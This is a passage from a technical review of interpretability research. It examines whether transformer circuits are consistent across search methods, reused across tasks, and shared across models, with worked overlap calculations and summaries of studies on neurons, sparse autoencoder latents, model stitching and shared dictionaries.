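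The largest circuits were about 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of sentences. Two circuits that each fail on a random 5% of sentences would agree on 90.5%. The low kappa therefore means that their few errors mostly fell on different sentences, a real but small difference. Comparing only circuits of the same size also reduced the rate of conflicting statements from 73% to 27%, below the 42% for random subgraphs. A rate of 27% would still be a serious problem for anyone relying on a single circuit as evidence.

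### Whether the results conflict

The overlap figures come from very different comparisons:

| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, with a penalty on shared edges | 4% |
| GPT-2 small, same search with different random seeds | 19% |
| GPT-2 small, different analysts' settings (median) | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4b, different token frequencies | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4b, same token frequency | 39% |

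The two 4% figures have different causes. The penalized search discouraged overlap between circuits, which was more than four times as high without the penalty. Mahale's figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger one contains the smaller.

The remaining gap between 19% and 37% may come partly from the searches' different goals. DiscoGP required only that the circuit favor the correct name over the other name, whereas ACDC aimed to preserve the model's full output distribution. As with the OR gate, fewer circuits pass the stricter test. Chen, Jin and colleagues compared these two goals using another search method, Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between any two runs was 6% when circuits were scored only on the correct answer and 34% when they were scored on matching the full distribution.

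Chen, Jin and colleagues disagree with Bayat Makou and colleagues about what the model contains. Chen, Jin and colleagues say that their circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it runs each circuit with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero, and a backup that never operates in a normal run could also pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results also fit a model with several redundant pathways. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to record what each circuit contributes during a normal run, then ablate several circuits separately and together.

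## Comparing circuits across tasks

Researchers compare circuits from different tasks to find out whether a model reuses the same parts in the same roles. These circuits often overlap heavily, even when the tasks seem unrelated, so overlap alone is weak evidence that the model solves two tasks in the same way.

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Merullo and colleagues made the first strong case for reuse in 2023 by comparing indirect object identification with a task called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt gives one worked example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. The two tasks differ in grammar and subject matter, but both require the model to pick the right option from several in the prompt and copy it. GPT-2 Small did poorly on Colored Objects, so the researchers used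 GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with 384 attention heads.

Both circuits were traced with path patching, which Wang and colleagues had used to work backward from the output. To isolate one head's effect on a later head, the method changes the first head's output and holds the other heads at their saved values, so only the later head responds.

GPT-2 Medium handled the two tasks in similar ways. In both, early heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer to the output. The middle step in Colored Objects uses "content gatherer" heads to steer the mover heads toward the object in the question, while the other task uses inhibition heads to steer them away from a repeated name. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to that of random guessing among three colors. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads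 had almost no effect.

Taking the most important 2% of heads at each stage gives 32 heads across the two circuits, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. Two random sets of heads of this size would overlap by about 4%. Of the seven heads that are not shared, three inhibition heads and one negative mover head mattered only for the indirect object task, and three content gatherers mattered only for Colored Objects.

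### Repairing one task with heads from the other

On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colors but chose the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colors instead of only the wrong ones. The negative mover head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, was mostly inactive.

Merullo and colleagues predicted that these heads would help if they received the right signal. To test this, they forced all four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

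The researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that GPT-2 Medium could have solved the task alone. Pointing the negative mover head at two wrong colors was also almost certain to help. The inhibition heads were a better test, since they work mainly by changing what the mover heads do. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The account of the indirect object circuit had predicted these changes.

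The intervention is better evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap because it tested a claim, drawn from a different task, about what certain heads do. The overlap can't show whether the shared heads keep the same roles. The intervention also showed that the four heads, which were counted as differences between the circuits in the overlap score, could do their usual jobs in Colored Objects when they attended to the right words.

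### Pairs of tasks with less in common

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to call for a strategy similar to the indirect object task's, so the 78% overlap isn't typical of two arbitrary tasks. They also looked at a "greater-than" task, in which the model is told that a war lasted from 1732 to 17__ and must fill in a later year. In GPT-2 small, the circuit earlier researchers found for this task shared essentially nothing with the indirect object circuit. Of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's greater-than circuit, three were also in the indirect object circuit and four were in the Colored Objects circuit.

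The overlap in GPT-2 Medium is low partly because nine of the 18 components are MLP blocks, which could not count as shared because the researchers had traced the other two circuits through attention heads only. Three or four of the nine attention heads were shared. Similarly, in a task about naming capital cities, only four of 16 components were in both main circuits, but all four were among the seven heads.

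Merullo and colleagues say that MLP blocks play almost no part in the two main tasks. But Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small couldn't identify indirect objects without its later MLP blocks. A circuit diagram that included these blocks might show more overlap with the greater-than task, or it might show that the tasks use different blocks.

Overlap between the two main tasks also fell as models grew. Of the ten heads with the most direct effect on each task's output, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least five of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for indirect objects played the same role in Colored Objects, without being among the top ten for that task. Four copied the words they attended to, and one suppressed them. A larger model has more heads that can play each role, so two tasks may rely on the same method but different heads.

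### Measuring consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers kept the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. If C_i is this set for prompt i, the task's circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of the sets. Reuse within the task is

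reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C_i| ÷ |C_i|

To test whether the circuit matters, the researchers compared the effect of removing it with that of removing R, a random set from the rest of the model with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without R − accuracy without S) ÷ accuracy of the full model

They then tested whether the circuit matters more for its own task than other circuits do. If D(A, B) is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, then

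specificity gap = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

Suppose a model gets 95% of additions right. Removing the addition circuit lowers this to 20%, and removing another task's circuit lowers it to 25% on average. The specificity gap is the difference between the two drops, 75 − 70 = 5 points. The addition circuit is important for addition, but only slightly more so than other tasks' circuits are on average.

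The researchers ran these tests with two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that keeps the total effect constant from layer to layer. They also repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components:

| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
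| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

A task's circuit contains much the same components from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons show the opposite pattern. The researchers set the removed parts to zero, and the results were similar when they used average activity instead.

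A specificity gap near zero can mean that a circuit matters for every task or that it matters for none. The component circuits from RelP had a mean necessity of only 0.11, so their gaps could hardly be large. A large gap also can't appear on some tasks. Gemma 2 2B answered only about half of the held-out Boolean questions correctly, no better than guessing, so removing a circuit could hardly lower its accuracy.

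High reuse within a task isn't good evidence of a mechanism either. The researchers measured reuse throughout the training of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, using a stricter rule that counted only components appearing in at least 95% of the prompts' circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and fell to 26% or less for the rest of the main training stage. For most of that stage, the model was close to guessing on addition and on the multiple-choice tasks. The same components can therefore recur across prompts before the model has learned the task.

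The researchers also split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, using only components that appeared for every prompt. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. But when the components exclusive to addition were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore seems to depend on components that the other five tasks need much less.

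### How much overlap to expect by chance

Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while those that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23. The search method therefore affected a circuit's contents more than the task did.

To judge whether 0.56 is high, we need to know what overlap to expect if the tasks had nothing in common. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of a model's components share a fraction p² of them on average, and together they cover 2p − p². The expected overlap is roughly

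p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)

For p = 0.1, this is about 0.05, which makes 0.56 look like strong evidence of reuse.

EAP-IG selects MLP blocks far more often than attention heads. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, but a typical circuit of 23 components contains about 22 MLP blocks. If two tasks each used one random head and 22 random MLP blocks, they would share about 22 × 22 ÷ 26 = 18.6 blocks and almost never the same head. Together they would contain 46 − 18.6 = 27.4 different components, so their expected overlap would be 18.6 ÷ 27.4, or 0.68, even if the tasks had no algorithm in common. The overlap can't fall below 0.64, because two sets of 22 blocks out of 26 must share at least 18.

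In the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, the measured overlap between tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 and averaged about 0.8. The circuits contain so many MLP blocks that most of this overlap would arise by chance. The large number of shared blocks also helps explain why the specificity gap is near zero, since removing either of two such circuits removes most of the model's MLP blocks. It also undermines the random control, because a control with the same mix of parts would need 22 MLP blocks and only about four remain outside the circuit.

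The same calculation gives a different result for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Its circuits averaged about 58 components, of which about 20 were MLP blocks. Random circuits with that mix would overlap by about 0.16, but the measured average was about 0.35. All six circuits included the same 14 MLP blocks and three heads, compared with the three or four blocks and no heads expected by chance.

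Llama-3.2-3B therefore reuses components across tasks, although the three shared heads have very general roles. One sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which often means a head is doing little. Another attends to whatever matters in the prompt, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in an indirect object sentence. The third splits its attention between the start marker and the rest of the prompt. The researchers didn't analyze what the 14 MLP blocks do. These blocks could be running one shared algorithm, or each could hold separate information for each task.

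### Smaller units and lower reuse

Superposition could explain why tasks share MLP blocks but few neurons. If a block stores many features, addition and indirect object identification can use different features in the same block. Circuits made of neurons barely overlapped across tasks, except for the two sets of science questions, where the overlap was between 0.35 and 0.56.

Neurons may not match a model's features, so the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with SAE latents. The latents behaved much like neurons, with an average specificity gap of 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and about zero for components. Average reuse across the six tasks was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The latent circuits averaged 226 units, about one tenth of the neuron circuits' average of 2,242. Larger SAE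 dictionaries did not raise reuse on the three tasks the researchers checked.

Indirect object identification shows why low reuse is hard to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 latents appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts, yet removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing the most important 10% of latents for each prompt instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers concluded that the common latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

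A low reuse score doesn't show that the model uses a different method on each prompt. Suppose a mover head copies "Mary" in one sentence and "Tom" in another, using a separate latent for each name. The head does the same job both times, but neither latent would appear in half the prompts. The reuse score would count the head as shared and the two latents as unrelated.

### Testing whether a circuit works on another task

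So far, a circuit that serves many tasks has looked like a failure to isolate any one of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also considers the opposite interpretation, that models learn general operations during training, such as finding information in the prompt, that support many behaviors. If so, the shared parts would be worth studying for their own sake, and the important evidence would be whether parts found on one task can perform another.

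Overlap between two tasks' circuits can't show whether one circuit would work for both tasks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared EAP-IG with an older version of attribution patching. Both methods produced circuits that overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. They concluded that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. To measure it across tasks, a researcher can keep only one task's circuit and see how well the model does the other task.

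In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared circuits in a 58-million-parameter transformer that they had trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. These included copying a string, reversing it, and "echo", which copies the string and repeats its last symbol. The circuits for echo, for repeating the whole string and for swapping its first and last symbols could all copy strings well, which makes sense because copying is part of each operation. Many operations produce the same symbols at some positions, so a circuit can score well on a task it cannot do. The researchers therefore also scored circuits on only the positions where the two operations' correct outputs differed. For the copy circuit on the echo task, this meant scoring only the last symbol.

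Mondorf and colleagues also used set operations to combine circuits, and the combined circuits could account for behavior that the originals could not. This supports the idea of building blocks more directly than overlap does. But they trained the model only on operations designed to combine, so language models may not be organized this way. A union of two circuits is also larger than either one, and larger circuits tend to perform better even without a shared mechanism.

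Transfer in language models appears to be narrower. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared ten tasks in five models. They ran each model on prompts from task A, kept only the edges in task B's circuit, and filled every other edge with activity from a corrupted prompt for task A. They scored the result the same way as faithfulness, and usually divided that score by the score of task A's own circuit.

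In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for calculating with digits and with number words performed similarly across tasks, so the form of the input mattered little. Circuits for grammatical agreement, choosing a pronoun and naming a word's category also transferred fairly well to one another. Circuits transferred much less between the linguistic and arithmetic groups. The circuits for finding the first operation to perform in an expression and for finding the main word in a phrase couldn't replace each other, even though both tasks depend on nested structure.

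This is evidence for reuse within a domain and against a large general circuit for language and arithmetic. It doesn't contradict the overlap between component circuits, because two tasks can use the same MLP block through different connections. Kisako and colleagues warn against treating low overlap as proof of independence. Some pairs of circuits shared few edges but transferred well, perhaps because a few edges accounted for much of the circuits' effect.

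Circuit size also affects these scores. When every circuit contained 2.5% of the model's edges, Llama's circuit for spelling out an expression in words could also do a fair amount of calculation. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers also tried the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on its own task, and transfer from the spelling circuits fell. They suggest that the fixed-size circuits had included edges that spelling didn't need.

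Ablation can also test whether components found on one task matter for another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen looked for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how many times each of two symbols appears in a long string. They then gave the model 16 short reports, such as that an item was open or that it was not closed, and asked whether one state had more support. Ablating eight heads chosen only on the symbol strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. But both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may help choose between "yes" and "no" rather than weigh evidence.

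In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) varied the answer format. They asked five models to judge texts, for example on grammar, similarity of meaning or the quality of a response, with either a rating from 1 to 5 or a label such as "yes" or "no". They call the components common to both formats the latent evaluator. In Gemma-3-12B, the rating circuits for any two of the five tasks shared about half or more of their components.

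To check that the evaluator wasn't simply needed for every task, Feldhus and colleagues removed it and tested the models' factual knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the evaluator consisted of nine MLP blocks and one head. Without it, the model still scored 84% on checking factual claims, compared with 48% when the researchers removed random components of the same types. In four of the five models, removing the evaluator did less damage than the random control on every knowledge test but one, while judgment collapsed as the researchers removed more of the evaluator's connections. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18%, well below the 56% average for random removals.

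This control is less strict than the one for Pythia. The evaluators are in the middle and late layers, but the random sets could come from any layer, including early ones that many tasks may depend on. Some of the evaluators' apparent specificity could therefore be due to their location.

In the strongest test, the researchers recorded the evaluator's activity while a model gave a high rating, then inserted it into a prompt that should have produced a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped the answer to the positive label at least 99% of the time on three tasks that had enough examples to judge. The model answered "yes" or "entailment" rather than "5", so the inserted activity carried a judgment that the model could express as either a rating or a label.

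The other models gave much weaker results. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the answer flipped less than 5% of the time in all four. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to later components that convert the judgment into a particular label, since directly adjusting a single direction in the evaluator's activity could still change the models' answers. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator's activity depends on the format, in which case the two formats would share components but use them differently.

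## Comparing features and circuits across models

Finding the same mechanisms in different models would save researchers even more work than finding them in different tasks. Suppose ten models each have 1,000 mechanisms. If no two models share any, explaining all ten takes 10,000 descriptions. If all ten share 800, it takes 800 descriptions for the shared mechanisms and 200 more for each model, or 2,800 in total. The "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues imagined would be a catalogue of these shared mechanisms.

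Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that two models can agree at several levels. The models may give the same outputs, follow the same steps, hold the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. A catalogue of one model's parts can save work on another only if they agree in the last way, which the other kinds of agreement don't guarantee.

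### The same algorithm in different circuits

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. One of the simplest groups is addition on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can solve this by turning each number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka ÷ 113, where k is a whole number. Performing the rotations for a and b one after the other adds their angles. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

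2 cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Any k from 1 to 56 works, and a network can add up the scores for several values of k to make the right answer stand out more.

For other groups, sets of matrices called irreducible representations replace the rotations. One network learned to combine the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Two of the six representations that the researchers tracked explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing the unexplained part of the logits did not change the loss.

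Networks with different architectures, groups and random seeds all learned this general algorithm, but they differed in which representations they used, how many, and in what order they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, where similarly trained models all form the same features and circuits. With weak universality, a catalogue entry can give the general algorithm for modular addition, but someone still has to find the values of k that each network uses.

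Circuits look similar in some respects across language models of different sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuits that kept 80% of a model's performance on four tasks, including indirect object identification. They repeated the search throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name mover heads emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Later in training, some heads stopped performing their function and others took over, but the method for finding the indirect object stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits.

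In the Pythia models, heads that suppress repeated names helped by lowering the probability of the wrong name, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues measured the heads against roles that researchers had already described in other models, so they could have missed a mechanism that only Pythia uses.

Newer comparisons find that similar circuits can be at very different depths in different models. *Beyond Patching* (2026) looked for attention heads that serve many tasks and found them in the first three layers of GPT-2 small but near the end of Pythia-160M, although both models have 12 layers. The evidence for the Pythia heads was weaker, partly because that model's gradients were noisier.

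*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active on every prompt containing it. The main measure was the fraction of these neurons that were not active when the keyword appeared only in a comment, a string or a variable name. The two models' rankings of the constructs had a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

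Wilam concludes that the same concepts have their own circuits in both models, but that those circuits are in different places and develop differently across layers. The similarity may come more from the programming languages than from the models, because constructs with ambiguous keywords had fewer neurons of their own, and the keywords are equally ambiguous for both models. The difference in layers could depend partly on the method, since Wilam used one activation threshold for both models, whose activations may differ in scale.

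### Matching individual neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared parts directly by comparing neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. Such models are about the most favorable case for universality. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens.

The best match among tens of thousands of neurons can look good by chance. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the search after mixing the other model's neurons together with a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer's activity. They then calculated

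excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation after mixing)

The mixed layer holds the same information, so a high excess correlation means that individual neurons correspond across models. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons were universal, compared with about 1.3% (1,253 of 98,304) in GPT-2 medium. Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. For example, some fired right after a comma, and others fired in medical text.

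Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way into training to 5.7% at three quarters, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

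Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the non-universal ones changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the model can't identify indirect objects without its later MLP blocks. The universal neurons may well matter more than the others, but this experiment is weak evidence that they account for most of the models' behavior.

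### How superposition hides shared features

Two models could share many features even if few of their neurons match, because superposition lets each model spread the same features across its neurons differently. These differences also distort measures that compare whole layers.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out the size of the effect for two common measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both check whether inputs that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. Suppose two models represent the same n features with m neurons each, the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and each model encodes them in its own random directions. The expected score is then roughly

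m ÷ (m + n)

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, two models that represent exactly the same features score about 0.09. By the same calculation, two models with 500 neurons and 1,000 features each that share only half their features score about half of 500 ÷ 1,500, or 0.17. The second pair scores higher even though it shares fewer features. Liu and colleagues found reversals like this in simulations.

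Real models may encode features more similarly to one another, which would reduce the distortion. Using an SAE to recover the features before comparing models can also undo some of the distortion. When Liu and colleagues trained SAEs using the true features, the similarity between models stayed close to 1 unless the compression was too severe to recover the features. SAEs trained without the true features restored part of the lost similarity.

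### Matching SAE latents

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs from pairs of related models. They first paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activity correlated best with its own on the same text. Then they compared the geometry of the paired latents, using measures that ignore how each model's space is rotated. One measure, SVCCA, finds the combinations of dimensions in the two spaces that correlate most strongly. Another, RSA, applied here to latents instead of inputs, tests whether latents that are close together in one model are also close in the other.

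For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same latents were paired at random. RSA, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairs. Both scores therefore depend heavily on pairing the latents correctly, but the distances agree much less than the SVCCA score suggests.

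These scores apply to a minority of latents. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several latents matched the same one. About 10% to 30% of the pairs usually remained, but only 7% did in a comparison of two Llama models, where the SVCCA score was 0.3. They say they expect only parts of the feature spaces to match.

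Some of the discarded latents may have real counterparts. The Gemma comparisons used 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice, too rarely for a reliable correlation. The SAEs themselves can also cause a failed match.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same model, using the same data in the same order. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers then matched the two SAEs' latents one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

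Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Each SAE therefore misses interpretable latents that another finds.

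If two SAEs for the same model share only 30% to 42% of their latents, a low match rate between SAEs for different models doesn't show that the models differ. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from Lan and colleagues, who used a different matching rule.

Some of the differences between SAEs come from dividing up the same space in different ways. In the earlier example of three colors in a plane, one SAE might learn latents for red, green and blue, and another might learn yellow, cyan and magenta. Each latent in the second set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbors in the first, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared. But both sets span the same plane, and adding yellow to magenta gives exactly red.

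Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and counted a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. Under this looser rule, 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training data, the unstable share fell but leveled off at about 8%.

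Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compare the two groups' importance fairly. Removing stable latents still did more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

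Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the main directions they spanned in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in another. By the researchers' measure of effective dimension, however, unstable latents spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so knowing which subspace they occupy only modestly narrows down their possible directions.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found latents that another training run would find. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered nearly as much of the loss as those trained on 500 million. But by Paulo and Belrose's standard, only 2% of the latents in a TopK-style SAE trained on 5 million tokens matched latents in the SAE trained on 500 million, compared with 29% for one trained on 50 million.

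### Stitching two models together

Researchers can also compare models without matching latents, by stitching two models together. They run one model up to some layer, convert its activations with a learned linear map plus a constant, and feed the result into the remaining layers of the second model. If such a simple conversion works, the two models must represent much of the same information in similar ways.

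Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for pairs of models from the same family. They trained a map in each direction to predict the other model's activity, with a penalty to make the two maps undo each other. The table shows the loss of each stitched model next to the losses of the originals:

| Starts in | Finishes in | Stitched loss | First model alone | Second model alone |
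|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 3.07 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 3.28 | 2.52 | 2.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 2.73 | 2.36 | 2.52 |

The stitched models still predict text reasonably well, but each is worse than either original. Starting in Gemma-2-2B and finishing in the larger model raises the loss by 0.76 nats compared with running Gemma-2-2B alone.

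The maps can also transfer an SAE from one model to another. An SAE moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the smaller model's activity has 2,304 dimensions and the larger one's has 3,584. Transferred SAEs were more useful as starting points for training. In the Pythia models, starting from one cut the computing power needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%. The researchers also transferred directions that make a model answer in a particular language, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

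A successful stitch can show that one model's information is available in another, but not that the two models use the same features. A linear map can mix directions freely, so it would connect a model that represents red, green and blue with one that represents yellow, cyan and magenta. A catalogue also has to record how each model divides that information into features.

### One dictionary for several models

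Training a single dictionary on several models forces them to share one list of latents. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all four.

The models tokenize text differently, so the researchers first aligned stretches of text that all four had finished processing. In half of the training steps, the four encoders jointly determined which 128 latents to use, with equal weight for each model. In the other half, the encoder of one randomly chosen model determined them, so that the dictionary would also work with a single model. The researchers trained each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activity from that model's latents and from the other models'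 latents.

The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on each model. When its reconstructions replaced the models' activations, it recovered 95.7% of the loss, compared with 96.3% for the separate SAEs, with mean ablation as the baseline. The activity of a shared latent also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the activity of latents paired after separate training.

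Some of this agreement results directly from training, which rewarded the models for activating the same latents at similar strengths. A better test is to add a model that wasn't used to build the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, froze its latents and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the added model. The frozen latents explained about 98% as much of the added model's variance as its dedicated SAE did. For Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, they explained slightly more than the dedicated SAE.

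The models still use the dictionary somewhat differently. When each model selected its 128 latents independently for the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four. Ognev and colleagues also scored how well each latent's effect on the output matched its meaning, and these scores correlated at only 0.48 between models. They conclude that the latents share meanings across models but that their functions align only partly. All four models receive the same text, so a latent that detects the word "United" can fire in each of them even if they use it differently afterward.

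The descriptions cover less than the explained variance suggests. An automatic labeling method produced one description for each shared latent, and the description clearly identified the latent in only 10.6% of the latent-and-model pairs tested. The rate was between 4.1% and 10.2% for the separate SAEs, so sharing latents isn't the cause of the low rate. A catalogue based on these descriptions would have clear entries for only a small part of the dictionary.

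### Why recurrence is not coverage

The share of latents that recur across models or training runs doesn't say how much of a model they explain. Suppose a dictionary explains 80% of a layer's variance and 60% of its latents also appear in another model. If the recurring latents carry half of the explained variance, they cover

0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

of the total. The other latents cover another 40%, and the dictionary misses the last 20%. If the recurring latents carried 90% of the explained variance instead, they would cover 72%. A recurrence rate of 60% is compatible with either figure, and coverage in the second model could be different again, because that model may use the same latents less.

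Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that recurring latents explain a disproportionate amount of the variance. But the SAE in their main experiment explained 89% of the variance, so the recurring latents could explain at most that much.

Choosing a dictionary for its recurrence can even reduce its coverage. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2:

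| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% |

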